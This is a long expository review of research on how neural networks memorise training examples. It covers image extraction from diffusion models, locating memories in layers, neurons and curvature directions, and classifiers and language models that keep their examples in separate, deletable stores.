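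Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also extracted training pictures from the later systems Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some outputs copied most of a training picture but changed part of it, which makes them harder to detect. These partial copies appeared even in systems whose makers had removed duplicates from the training set.

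*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports tests of whether a given picture was in the training set of a newer kind of generator, which builds a picture piece by piece. In one family of these models, the score of a simple test rose from 62.9 for the smallest model to 99.7 for the largest. The larger models therefore carry clearer traces of their training pictures, though such traces are weaker evidence of memorisation than a recovered copy.

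Generators reveal more about their training pictures than classifiers do, mainly because of what training rewards. A classifier lowers its loss by giving the right label, and once it does, memorising the colour of the sky doesn't help further. A generator's loss depends on errors across the whole picture, so every memorised detail can help. Capacity alone doesn't explain the difference, since Stable Diffusion has fewer than six weights per training picture and ResNet-50 has about twenty.

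Details of training pictures are also easier to recover from a generator than from a classifier. A generator outputs pictures that anyone can compare with the originals. ResNet-50 outputs a thousand scores, so someone looking for pictures in it has to work backwards from the weights. Nasr and colleagues found a difference even when they only tried to tell which pictures had been in the training set. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they identified over 70% of a diffusion model's training pictures, compared with less than 20% for the best classifiers. They note that this may be partly because diffusion models are trained for longer.

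### When does a generator stop copying?

A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce its training pictures. Suppose a model trains on two pictures and is given a noisy input. The guess with the lowest average error is a blend of the two, weighted by how well each fits the input. As the noise decreases, one picture takes nearly all the weight, and the model draws that picture. The same holds for a million training pictures. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network must grow with the number of training pictures to approximate this copying. The rule for generating new pictures of the same kind can be much more compact.

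Whether a network copies its training pictures also depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The network produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started later, after about 300 steps for each training picture, so it would begin at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 faces and 3 million with 10,000. Stopping between the two points gives a network that makes good pictures without copying, even though it has enough weights to copy. With a large enough training set, the network can't learn to copy however long it trains.

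The delay remained when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each picture appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. The delay therefore can't be explained only by each picture appearing less often in a larger set. They think the network learns the smooth, general part of the solution first, and the sharp details that belong to individual pictures much later. Arpit and colleagues found a similar order in classifiers.

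In two studies, smaller networks stopped copying their training images with smaller training sets than larger networks did. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), when the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of outputs that were new rather than copies rose from 34% to 100% for a smaller network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. The training budget was fixed, so the networks went through the smaller set more often, which partly determines the training-set size at which copying stops. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches.

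Another way to recognise generalisation is to train two generators on different pictures of the same kind and compare what they produce. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that models that generalise produce nearly indistinguishable ranges of pictures, while the output of models that copy depends heavily on the particular pictures they were trained on. If two generators trained on separate sets of tank photographs produce the same range of tanks, they must have learned mostly what the two sets have in common.

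*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical systems have so much data that any reasonable training budget would run out before copying began. That may be right for the typical picture, but Stable Diffusion copied some pictures while generating new ones from most captions. A picture with 100 duplicates affects training far more than one with none, so it can be memorised long before the rest. Tests that average over many outputs could easily miss such copies. Those that Nasr and colleagues identified made up at most 0.03% of the 175 million pictures they generated, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies.

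## Are memorised examples held in a separate part of the weights?

A high memorisation score shows that a network has memorised the label of one odd photograph, such as the tank under a tarpaulin, but not which weights store that label. If a small group of weights held the memorised examples and the rest held the categories, deleting that group would leave a network that still recognises tanks. Researchers have looked for such a group among layers, neurons and directions in weight space (ways of changing many weights together in fixed proportions).

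Most of these studies create the memories with label noise, for instance by labelling a tank "teapot".

### Do the last layers memorise?

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested a common belief that early layers generalise and the last few memorise. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on datasets of small images, with 10% of the labels wrong, and examined the layers in three ways.

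They began by adding up the gradients that correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures produce at each layer. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled tenth contributed about as much in total as the other nine tenths, so each mislabelled picture pushed the weights roughly ten times as hard. No layer received notably more from the mislabelled pictures than the others did. The two groups also pushed in nearly opposite directions at every layer. Some of this is expected, because wherever training has nearly settled, the total gradient is close to zero and the two contributions have to be about equal and opposite.

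In their next test, called rewinding, Maini and colleagues replaced one layer of the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training. Until the 30th of 50 passes through the data, the network reproduced the wrong labels for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled pictures. Yet with a final layer from before that point, the finished network still reproduced most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most varied between network designs, and were much the same as those that mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

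In the retraining test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network went back to giving the mislabelled pictures nearly all their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The frozen layers must therefore have held enough information to produce the wrong labels without what the reset layer had originally learned from those pictures. For example, if the earlier layers give a mislabelled tank the features of a teapot, a last layer retrained on correctly labelled pictures will label it a teapot. If the wrong labels don't return, that doesn't prove the reset layer had stored them, because the retrained layer may have settled on different weights.

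### About five neurons for each wrong label

Maini and colleagues then counted how many neurons they had to switch off to change the network's answer for a picture. They tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, each time switching off the neuron that mattered most to the answer for that picture and least to the answers for others. Changing the answer took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers, in similar proportions for both groups.

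The experiment measures how many neurons it takes to break an answer, so other neurons could also help store the memory even if disrupting five is enough to break it. Wrong labels might also break easily for a simpler reason. What the network has learned about other tanks makes "tank" a likely answer for the mislabelled picture, so a small disturbance can change the answer back.

The neurons can't be separate for each picture either. With 10% label noise, 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures have wrong labels. Giving each of those pictures five neurons of its own would take 25,000 neurons, far more than a ResNet-9 has. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) says that in networks that only memorise, examples share updates and may need the same limited room in the weights, so learning one can slow the learning of others.

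*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tries to divide a whole network in two. It uses networks trained on arithmetic examples, some with wrong answers, and each network's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. The method ranks the neurons by importance, assigns the high-ranking ones to generalisation and the low-ranking ones to the memorised errors, and runs each group as a separate network. The two groups' outputs add up to the original output however the neurons are divided, so a division is informative only if one group gives the right answers and the other gives the memorised errors.

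### Reserving neurons for memories

Training can also force the network to store memorised examples separately. Maini and colleagues adapted dropout, a common method that switches off random neurons during training. Their version, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons in each layer always on. Each training picture gets a fixed set of extra neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons.

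| Collection | Mislabelled pictures given their wrong label | Correctly labelled training pictures right | New pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The wrong labels almost disappeared, and accuracy on new pictures rose slightly. In the same setting, a network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels. The separation was not perfect, and more wrong labels remained after the switch-off when the network had more always-on neurons.

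The network also began to misclassify about 9% of the training pictures that had kept their original CIFAR-10 labels. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in CIFAR-10 itself, and such pictures tend to have high memorisation scores. The reserved neurons had therefore stored memories of these pictures as well as the deliberately mislabelled ones.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method for language models called Memorization Sinks, which activates a different set of memorisation neurons for each sequence of text. Such methods show that a network can store memorised examples separately from general knowledge when training makes it do so, but not that ordinary training produces this separation.

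### Memories in networks trained without labels

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied memorisation without using wrong labels. They used self-supervised learning (SSL), which trains a network on unlabelled pictures. Typically, the network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph, such as two different crops.

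To measure memorisation in a layer, Wang and colleagues trained one network with a picture and another without it. If the first network's activations for altered copies of the picture are much closer together than the second's, the layer has memorised something about it. The score runs from 0 to 1. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. Each layer's score includes memorisation inherited from earlier layers, so this rise doesn't show that memorisation happens mainly in the late ones. The increase from one layer to the next was nearly constant, between 0.027 and 0.034. For the 50 most memorised pictures, the score rose from 0.144 to 0.817, and every layer again contributed.

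Wang and colleagues' score for single neurons works like the selectivity index, but compares one picture with all the others instead of one category with the rest. High-scoring neurons appeared in every layer, including the first. When they trained the same design with labels, most neurons in the later layers responded most strongly to whole categories instead. What a neuron responds to therefore depends partly on the training objective.

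A neuron can score high on a picture even if the network hasn't memorised it. For example, a neuron that detects tarpaulins would respond strongly to the only tarpaulin in the collection even if the network had never trained on that photograph. But Wang and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without particular pictures, and the pictures that produced the highest neuron scores tended to score high in this comparison too. That makes memorisation a more likely explanation for many of these neurons.

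The high-scoring neurons also helped with classification. With all neurons intact, a simple classifier trained on the network's features got 70.4% of CIFAR-10 right. Its accuracy fell to 49.2% when the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of neurons, compared with 56.8% when they removed a random 10% and 62.6% when they removed the lowest-scoring 10%. If the high-scoring neurons held only details specific to single photographs, removing them should have done little harm to the classification of new ones.

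### Can one neuron hold a copied picture?

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) reported that Stable Diffusion's copying of training pictures relies on a small part of the network, even though a copied picture contains much more information than a wrong label. The study used captions that make the generator reproduce a training picture, and searched the layers through which the text influences the picture. Its method switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to such a caption until the copying stops, then switches them back on one by one to find out which were necessary.

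Switching off a median of four neurons was enough to stop the model from copying a training picture exactly, and for 28 captions one neuron was enough. Switching these neurons off reduced the similarity between the output and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 (1 means identical), while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Two neurons accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so neither was specific to a single picture.

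One neuron can't contain a whole photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Switching off the neurons is a little like deleting the tank row from a classifier, which removes the answer but leaves the features that led to it.

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pictures were still in the generator after they disabled the neurons or weights that two published methods had identified. They searched for other inputs that would reproduce the pictures, and recovered nearly all of them after using the method from *Finding NeMo* and most after using the other method. The same amount of searching did not reproduce pictures that the generator had not memorised, so the search was not supplying the missing details.

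Many different inputs could make a generator reproduce the same memorised picture. In the first step of generation, the activations for these inputs differed about as much as the activations for captions of different memorised pictures. The two methods also selected different weights depending on the input. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memories in these generators aren't local. To remove the memories, the researchers retrained all the weights so that the newly found inputs produced similar but different pictures. Almost none of the memorised pictures could then be recovered.

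This is strong evidence that disabling the trigger leaves the picture in the network, but weaker evidence that the picture has no particular location. Different activations in the first step could still lead the generator to rely on the same weights later, when it fills in the details. But nobody has identified a small set of weights whose removal reliably deletes one picture and leaves the generator working well.

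### Sharp alone, flat on average

A memory may be spread over many neurons and still occupy its own directions in weight space. One way to look for such directions is to measure loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Near the end of training, the loss for one picture along a direction is roughly

rise in loss = ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

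Earlier studies found that the loss on memorised examples tends to curve sharply as the weights change, presumably because the answers depend on a precise combination of weights. Suppose the loss on the tank under the tarpaulin has a curvature of 50 along some direction. Moving the weights by 0.2 in that direction raises the loss by ½ × 50 × 0.2², or 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Along a direction with a curvature of 1, the same move raises the loss by only 0.02.

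Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that averaging curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures. A direction that affects edge detection has a curvature of 1 for every picture, so its average is 1. The direction with a curvature of 50 for the tarpaulin picture has a curvature of 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.05. Memorising another 100 unusual pictures doesn't raise that average if each uses a direction of its own. Directions that many pictures share therefore look sharper on average than directions that matter to only one.

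If this is right, sorting the directions by average curvature should separate those that store shared knowledge from those that store memorised examples, even if no one has labelled which examples those are.

### Splitting a layer by its curvature

Calculating the curvature of a whole network exactly would require a table with one row and one column for every weight. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each layer's table of weights separately. It relies on the fact that the slope for each weight is the incoming activation times the error signal at the output. The procedure for one layer is as follows:

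1. Run a sample of examples through the network and record the activations a that enter the layer. Draw a label for each example from the network's own predicted probabilities, and record the error signals g that come back to the layer's output. The true labels aren't needed.
2. Find the main directions of variation among the activations. Each direction v has a strength μ, the average of (v · a)². Do the same for the error signals, which gives directions u with strengths λ.
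3. Pair every incoming direction with every outgoing one. The estimated curvature of a pair is λ × μ.
4. Rewrite the layer's weights as a sum over these pairs. The amount belonging to a pair is u · Wv, where W is the table of weights.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, such as 75%. Set the others to zero and convert the result back into ordinary weights.

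Suppose a small layer has two incoming directions, one for tracks, with a strength of 9, and one for tarpaulins, with a strength of 1. Its two outgoing directions have strengths of 4 and 1.

| Pair | Estimated curvature | Amount before | Amount after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks, first output | 9 × 4 = 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracks, second output | 9 × 1 = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Tarpaulin, first output | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
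| Tarpaulin, second output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 0 |

The curvatures add up to 50, and the top pair accounts for 72% of that, so a 75% threshold also requires the next pair. The edit removes the largest amount in the table, 3, because that amount belongs to a direction that hardly any example uses. The edit would remove it whether the direction held a wrong label or a useful fact about tarpaulins.

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that few inputs need, whereas K-FAC only sorts directions by how much they matter on average.

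### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tried the edit on ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, which they had trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. They estimated the curvature from 10,000 training pictures and edited the feed-forward layers in the network's first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they tried singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that splits a table of weights into parts and ranks them by size, ignoring curvature.

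| Network | Mislabelled pictures given their wrong label | Mislabelled pictures given their true label | New pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| After SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| After K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Removing the flat directions made the network give most of the mislabelled pictures their true labels. It had never received those labels, so it must have worked them out from what it had learned about other pictures. The edit also improved its answers on new pictures, though the same network trained without noise got 77.2% of them right. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 68.7% as the network's accuracy before the edit.

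The K-FAC and SVD edits removed the same share of wrong labels, which weakens the case that curvature is special. However, K-FAC preserved more of what the network had learned about categories. Editing two of the twelve blocks was enough, but as with edits to facts in language models, this doesn't prove that those blocks held the memories.

Correctly labelled and memorised pictures share some directions. In the last block, the sharpest 10% of directions were over twice as active on correctly labelled pictures as on memorised ones, but the memorised pictures used them too.

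### Arithmetic and rare facts go too

Language models memorise some text without any deliberate noise. Merullo and colleagues collected passages that OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, could recite from its training text. After they edited three of its layers, the share it recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. After a rival method, which needs examples of what to remove, the model still recited 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations.

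It also affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On a word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It retained common facts best. Its accuracy fell by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives but barely changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

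The losses among rare facts are expected if the edit removes the parts of the weights that few examples use. A rare fact is useful, but on average it looks much like a memorised passage. The loss in arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised individual sums or may have a general method that depends on precise, rarely used directions. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also don't claim to have erased the memories permanently, since further training could bring them back.

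### Noise images and wrong labels behave differently

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of edit on a network small enough to compute Fisher information directly instead of estimating it with K-FAC. Fisher information measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change.

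Researchers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise, each with a random label. They then kept only the sharpest directions in one layer at a time. With 45 directions left in the first layer, the network was close to its maximum accuracy on photographs, both those it had trained on and new ones, but it gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorised labels. In the last layer, by contrast, accuracy on noise images and photographs rose together as the researchers kept more directions. By that stage, the network had apparently converted both into the same kinds of feature.

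In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real photographs wrong labels. Keeping the sharpest directions in the first layer again favoured the correct labels, though it didn't remove the wrong ones completely. In a layer near the end, the memorised labels separated fairly well when the researchers measured the Fisher information on correctly labelled pictures only, but much less well when they used a sample of the whole training set. When they combined all the layers, the separation failed.

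This is a practical problem because someone who wants to remove unknown errors can't first set aside the pictures that have them. It also means that the boundary between shared and private directions depends partly on which examples one averages over, so it isn't a fixed property of the weights.

Bernstein and colleagues also calculated how much each picture contributes to each direction in the first layer. Photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise images the flat ones. But when the memorised examples were photographs with wrong labels, they contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones in every direction, from sharpest to flattest. A mislabelled photograph of a tank still shows edges, tracks and a barrel, so the network uses much of the same processing for it as for any other tank.

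Their simplest model explains why removing flat directions can help. Each example has r informative features and d random ones, which act like a barcode. The barcode says nothing about the true label, but in a limited training set it identifies individual examples, so the model can use it to fit their wrong labels. If the model learns from n examples, deleting the barcode weights after training lowers its error on new examples by

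variance of the label noise × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is 100/889 of the noise variance, or about 11%. With 10,000 examples, it is about 1%, because the accidental matches between barcodes and wrong labels largely average out.

The formula assumes one can tell the barcode from the informative features. If an informative feature varies too little, its direction can't be distinguished from the barcode, and the edit deletes both. When few labels are wrong, the harm from losing the feature outweighs the benefit of deleting the barcode, so it is best to delete nothing.

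### Right answers inside a network that memorises

When a network fits many wrong labels, its accuracy on new pictures drops. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found evidence that the network still has the features that distinguish the categories but uses them badly.

They trained networks on partly random labels, then used the activations at each layer to build a new classifier. For each label, they found the main directions along which the activations of its training pictures lie. A new picture gets the label whose directions come closest to its activations. The method uses only the labels the network trained on, including the wrong ones.

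On handwritten digits with about 72% of the labels changed, the network got 34% of new digits right, while the classifier built on its later layers got over 80%. On small pictures of clothing, the network got 25% and the classifier about 75%. The same classifier often reproduced nearly all the wrong training labels too, so one set of activations could support both the memories and the categories.

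The new classifier accounts for some of this result. With ten categories and 72% of the labels changed, 28% of the pictures of any digit still have the right label, against 8% for each wrong one. A method that summarises all the pictures with a given label can pick up this difference even if the network contributes nothing. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also applied the method directly to the pixels, and found that later layers often gave better results than the pixels did, which means the network had improved the features despite the noise.

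In a later paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) changed the networks themselves. They reduced each label's summary to a single direction and replaced the rows of the last layer with these directions, without further training. In most cases, this immediately raised accuracy on new pictures. The new rows resemble category averages, as do the rows that neural collapse produces.

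ResNet-18, the most modern network Ketha and Ramaswamy tested, was an exception. Its hidden accuracy was in the early layers, where replacing the last layer couldn't recover it, and with little label noise the replacement made the network worse. In the other networks, much of the damage to generalisation came from how the last layer combined the features. This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that the last layers are rarely needed to reproduce wrong labels, because Ketha and Ramaswamy measured answers to new pictures instead.

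### Are wrong labels a fair test?

The main objection to this research is that a mislabelled tank may be a poor substitute for a rare one. To label a tank "teapot", the network has to override what it has learned from every other tank. The tank under the tarpaulin has the right label, and any visible tracks or barrel already make the network more likely to give that label. Remembering it may take only a small adjustment to features that the network uses for other tanks. Wrong labels could therefore make memorised examples seem to be stored more separately than they usually are.

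Maini and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their layer tests without label noise, on unusual pictures that networks tend to get wrong unless they train on them. These memories were also spread over many layers. When they retrained any one layer using only typical pictures, the network got all the unusual ones right again. They conclude that memories of unusual pictures are even harder to locate than memories of mislabelled ones. Alternatively, the retrained layer may have recognised the unusual pictures from features they share with typical ones, in which case there was less memorisation to locate.

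Removing memorised wrong labels improves a network, but rare examples and isolated facts can be worth keeping. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from this observation and studies networks that have to learn a general rule and memorise facts at the same time. The losses in OLMo-2 illustrate the problem, because the edit could separate widely used directions from rarely used ones but could not separate errors from rare facts.

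The pairs of pictures that Feldman and Zhang found in ImageNet would allow a more natural test, since in each pair, memorising one training photograph helps a network label one particular new photograph. Someone could remove the flat directions from a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels and measure its accuracy on those new photographs. If the memories are separate, accuracy should fall on those photographs and hardly anywhere else. If accuracy on ordinary tanks fell as well, the directions that hold the odd photographs would also help the network recognise tanks in general. None of these studies ran this test.

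## Can a system recognise with its examples kept in a separate store?

A classifier can be built to keep its examples outside the weights, in an external memory that the program searches whenever it gets a new picture. This is close to what newcomers imagine, except that the better systems of this kind don't compare pixels.

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an ImageNet classifier that keeps its examples in a separate database. A trained network, the encoder, turns each of the 1.28 million training pictures into a vector, a list of numbers like the 2,048 activations that reach ResNet-50's last layer. The database holds these vectors and their labels, but not the pictures. To classify a new photograph, the program computes its vector, finds the stored vectors that point in the most similar directions, and takes a vote among their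 labels. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout.

Each neighbour's vote has a weight of 1 / (2 + rank), where the nearest neighbour has rank 0. Suppose the five nearest are two tanks followed by three half-tracks. The tanks get 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83, and the half-tracks get 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 0.62, so the answer is "tank". With equal votes, the half-tracks would win three to two.

| Method, using the same encoder | ImageNet checking pictures right |
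|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | 81.1% |
| Several neighbours, equal votes | 83.2% |
| Several neighbours, weighted by rank | 83.6% |
| Linear classifier trained on the vectors | 86.3% |
| Language model given the 50 nearest neighbours | 88.5% |

The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got only 69.6% right without the neighbours. The right label appears among the 100 nearest neighbours for about 98% of the pictures, so many mistakes come from the vote, not the search. *DeepTaxon* (2026) describes a similar gap in species identification and proposes closing it with a model that reasons through the retrieved candidates.

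Simple voting is therefore 2.7 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same vectors. It also takes more space. The encoder has about 300 million weights, and the store adds some 5 gigabytes if each vector has 1,024 numbers, which is usual for a network of this design. With newer encoders, *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports a best nearest-neighbour accuracy of 86.6%. This matches EfficientNetV2, a conventionally trained network, but is lower than the accuracy of the strongest such networks.

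### Adding and removing "tank"

Suppose the store contains every ImageNet category except "tank". We can add the category by running the encoder on some photographs of tanks and saving the vectors with the label "tank". This doesn't change any weights, whereas ResNet-50 would need a new row of weights in its last layer and training to set them.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this by adding 64 categories that were not among ImageNet's original thousand. The system labelled about 87% of the new categories' pictures correctly, and its accuracy on the original categories changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. Even with only one stored picture per category, it labelled 59% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly.

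We remove the category by deleting its entries from the store. This leaves the features intact, as deleting ResNet-50's tank row does, so putting the entries back restores the category immediately.

The store also makes it easy to measure what one picture contributes without retraining, because the program can list the neighbours behind each answer. Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each stored picture contributed to a wrong label for another training picture. Reducing the votes of the pictures with the highest counts raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%.

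Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) replaces the contents of the memory when the categories change, and *DINO-KNN* (2026) labels each patch of a picture by comparing it with stored patches. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) argues that retrieval helps most with rare classes, because common ones dominate ordinary training. Retrieving a stored example can then serve the same purpose as memorising an unusual picture does in Feldman's theory of ordinary classifiers.

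### How much of the recognising does the encoder do?

The store supplies the labels, but the encoder determines which vectors lie close together. If an encoder measured only average colour, a green tank and a green truck would get nearly the same vector, and storing more tanks wouldn't separate them. A useful encoder has to respond to tracks and turrets in some form, and that ability is in its weights.

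Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, show how much this matters. They stored ImageNet's training pictures and classified new ones by nearest neighbour, changing only what the encoder had learned from:

| What the encoder trained on | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 1.8% |
| Abstract patterns drawn by simple programs | 37.9% |
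| Places, a collection of photographs of scenes | 47.3% |
| ImageNet's own photographs, without labels | 68.9% |

The same stored examples were almost useless with one encoder and fairly effective with another. Still, the result in the second row is good evidence that a real separation is possible, because its encoder had never trained on a photograph. That encoder even beat the Places encoder at telling flowers apart, 75.2% to 59.5%.

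The system's mistakes on ImageNet suggest that it lacked information about which parts belong to the same object. In a picture of a weighing scale, it represented the dial's face and hand as unrelated, while an encoder trained on photographs represented them as parts of one object. It might similarly match a tank's tracks to one stored picture and its turret to another. The missing information seems to come from real pictures, and training puts it in the weights.

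The encoder that Geirhos and colleagues used was trained on 142 million pictures, without labels, according to *DINOv2* (2023). *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model* (2025) lists about 69% of them under ImageNet collections, including 41 million under the thousand-category version. That version has only 1.28 million training pictures, so most of the 41 million were probably chosen because they resembled pictures in it.

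The 64 added categories were new to the store, but the encoder may well have trained on similar things. In another test, Geirhos and colleagues left one species at a time out of a store of animals and plants. The system assigned 35.2% of the pictures of the missing species to the right genus. The encoder had placed the species near its relatives even though the store held no examples of it.

### Does deleting an entry delete the picture?

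Geirhos and colleagues say deleting a picture from the store removes it completely, but only if the encoder didn't train on that picture. Otherwise, traces may remain in the encoder's weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoid this problem by training the encoder on abstract patterns, so real photographs are kept only in the store. They could also measure each photograph's exact influence by removing it and comparing the answers. Fewer than 0.6% of the stored photographs changed any test answer when removed, presumably because other neighbours usually supplied the same label.

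Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, accept a weaker separation in exchange for accuracy. Their system, MUNKEY, gives every training picture a fixed key from a frozen encoder and a short vector that training adjusts. A second network classifies a new picture by combining its pixels with the vectors of its nearest neighbours. During training, the program sometimes hides the picture and sometimes the vector, so the network learns to use both.

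MUNKEY forgets a picture by deleting its key and vector, which takes almost no time. Methods that adjust the weights of an ordinary network took between 106 and 1,941 seconds on CIFAR-10. After forgetting a tenth of the training pictures, MUNKEY classified 92.6% of new pictures correctly, compared with 91.1% for plain lookup. The difference was larger on photographs of skin diseases, where the frozen encoder's earlier training was less relevant: 81.1% compared with 74.6%.

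However, the second network also trained on the deleted pictures. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages this network to leave individual details to the store but doesn't guarantee that it will. A test for identifying which pictures a network trained on did little better than guessing, even on the second network alone. This is evidence that few detectable traces remained, though a stronger test might find some.

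This objection recurs in work on systems that recognise individual people. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) criticises an earlier design because deleting a person's memory component leaves behind a network already trained on that person. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) removes a person's entries and then adjusts the network's weights again, but offers no formal guarantee that the person has been forgotten.

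Deletion can be incomplete even in the database. To speed up searches, large stores use an index that links similar vectors, and the search follows those links. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, marked 70% of the vectors in such an index as deleted. The search never returned the deleted vectors, but for each of the 100 queries audited, it still compared the query with at least one of them. Rebuilding the index without them solved the problem.

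### Moving facts out of a language model

In language models, the stored examples are usually passages or facts rather than pictures. *Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential early designs. The nearest-neighbour language model kNN-LM (2020) finds stored contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into the model's prediction. If the model gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.1 as Napoleon's birthplace and the neighbours give it 0.9, an equal mix gives 0.5. RETRO (2022) retrieves passages and feeds them into the network through extra attention layers.

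A separate store of examples can improve a network's predictions, but it mostly adds to what the weights contain. The network still learns to predict the names and dates in its training text, so deleting a passage from the store may not remove the facts it contains from the system.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training so that the network learned to look up facts in a database. They used another model to mark the facts in Wikipedia and stored 54.6 million of them, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. They then inserted a lookup before each fact in the training text and left the looked-up value out of the loss, so the network learned when and how to look up a birthplace but wasn't directly trained to predict it.

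The model with a separate store, which has 382 million weights, scored 31.9 on a measure of factual accuracy in writing biographies. An ordinary model of the same size and training scored 14.0, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0. The comparison with Llama somewhat favours the smaller model, which had trained only on Wikipedia. A common alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, puts whole documents in front of the question. In a test with slightly smaller models, it scored lower than the separate-store model on biographies (20.1 against 23.9) but much higher on completing factual statements (75.8% against 58.7%). Whole documents can supply facts that don't fit the store's three-part format.

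Co-LMLM drops that format. Its entries are short pieces of text, and the model searches for them with a vector of its own activations. These are the results for a version with 360 million weights that trained on Wikipedia:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
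| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
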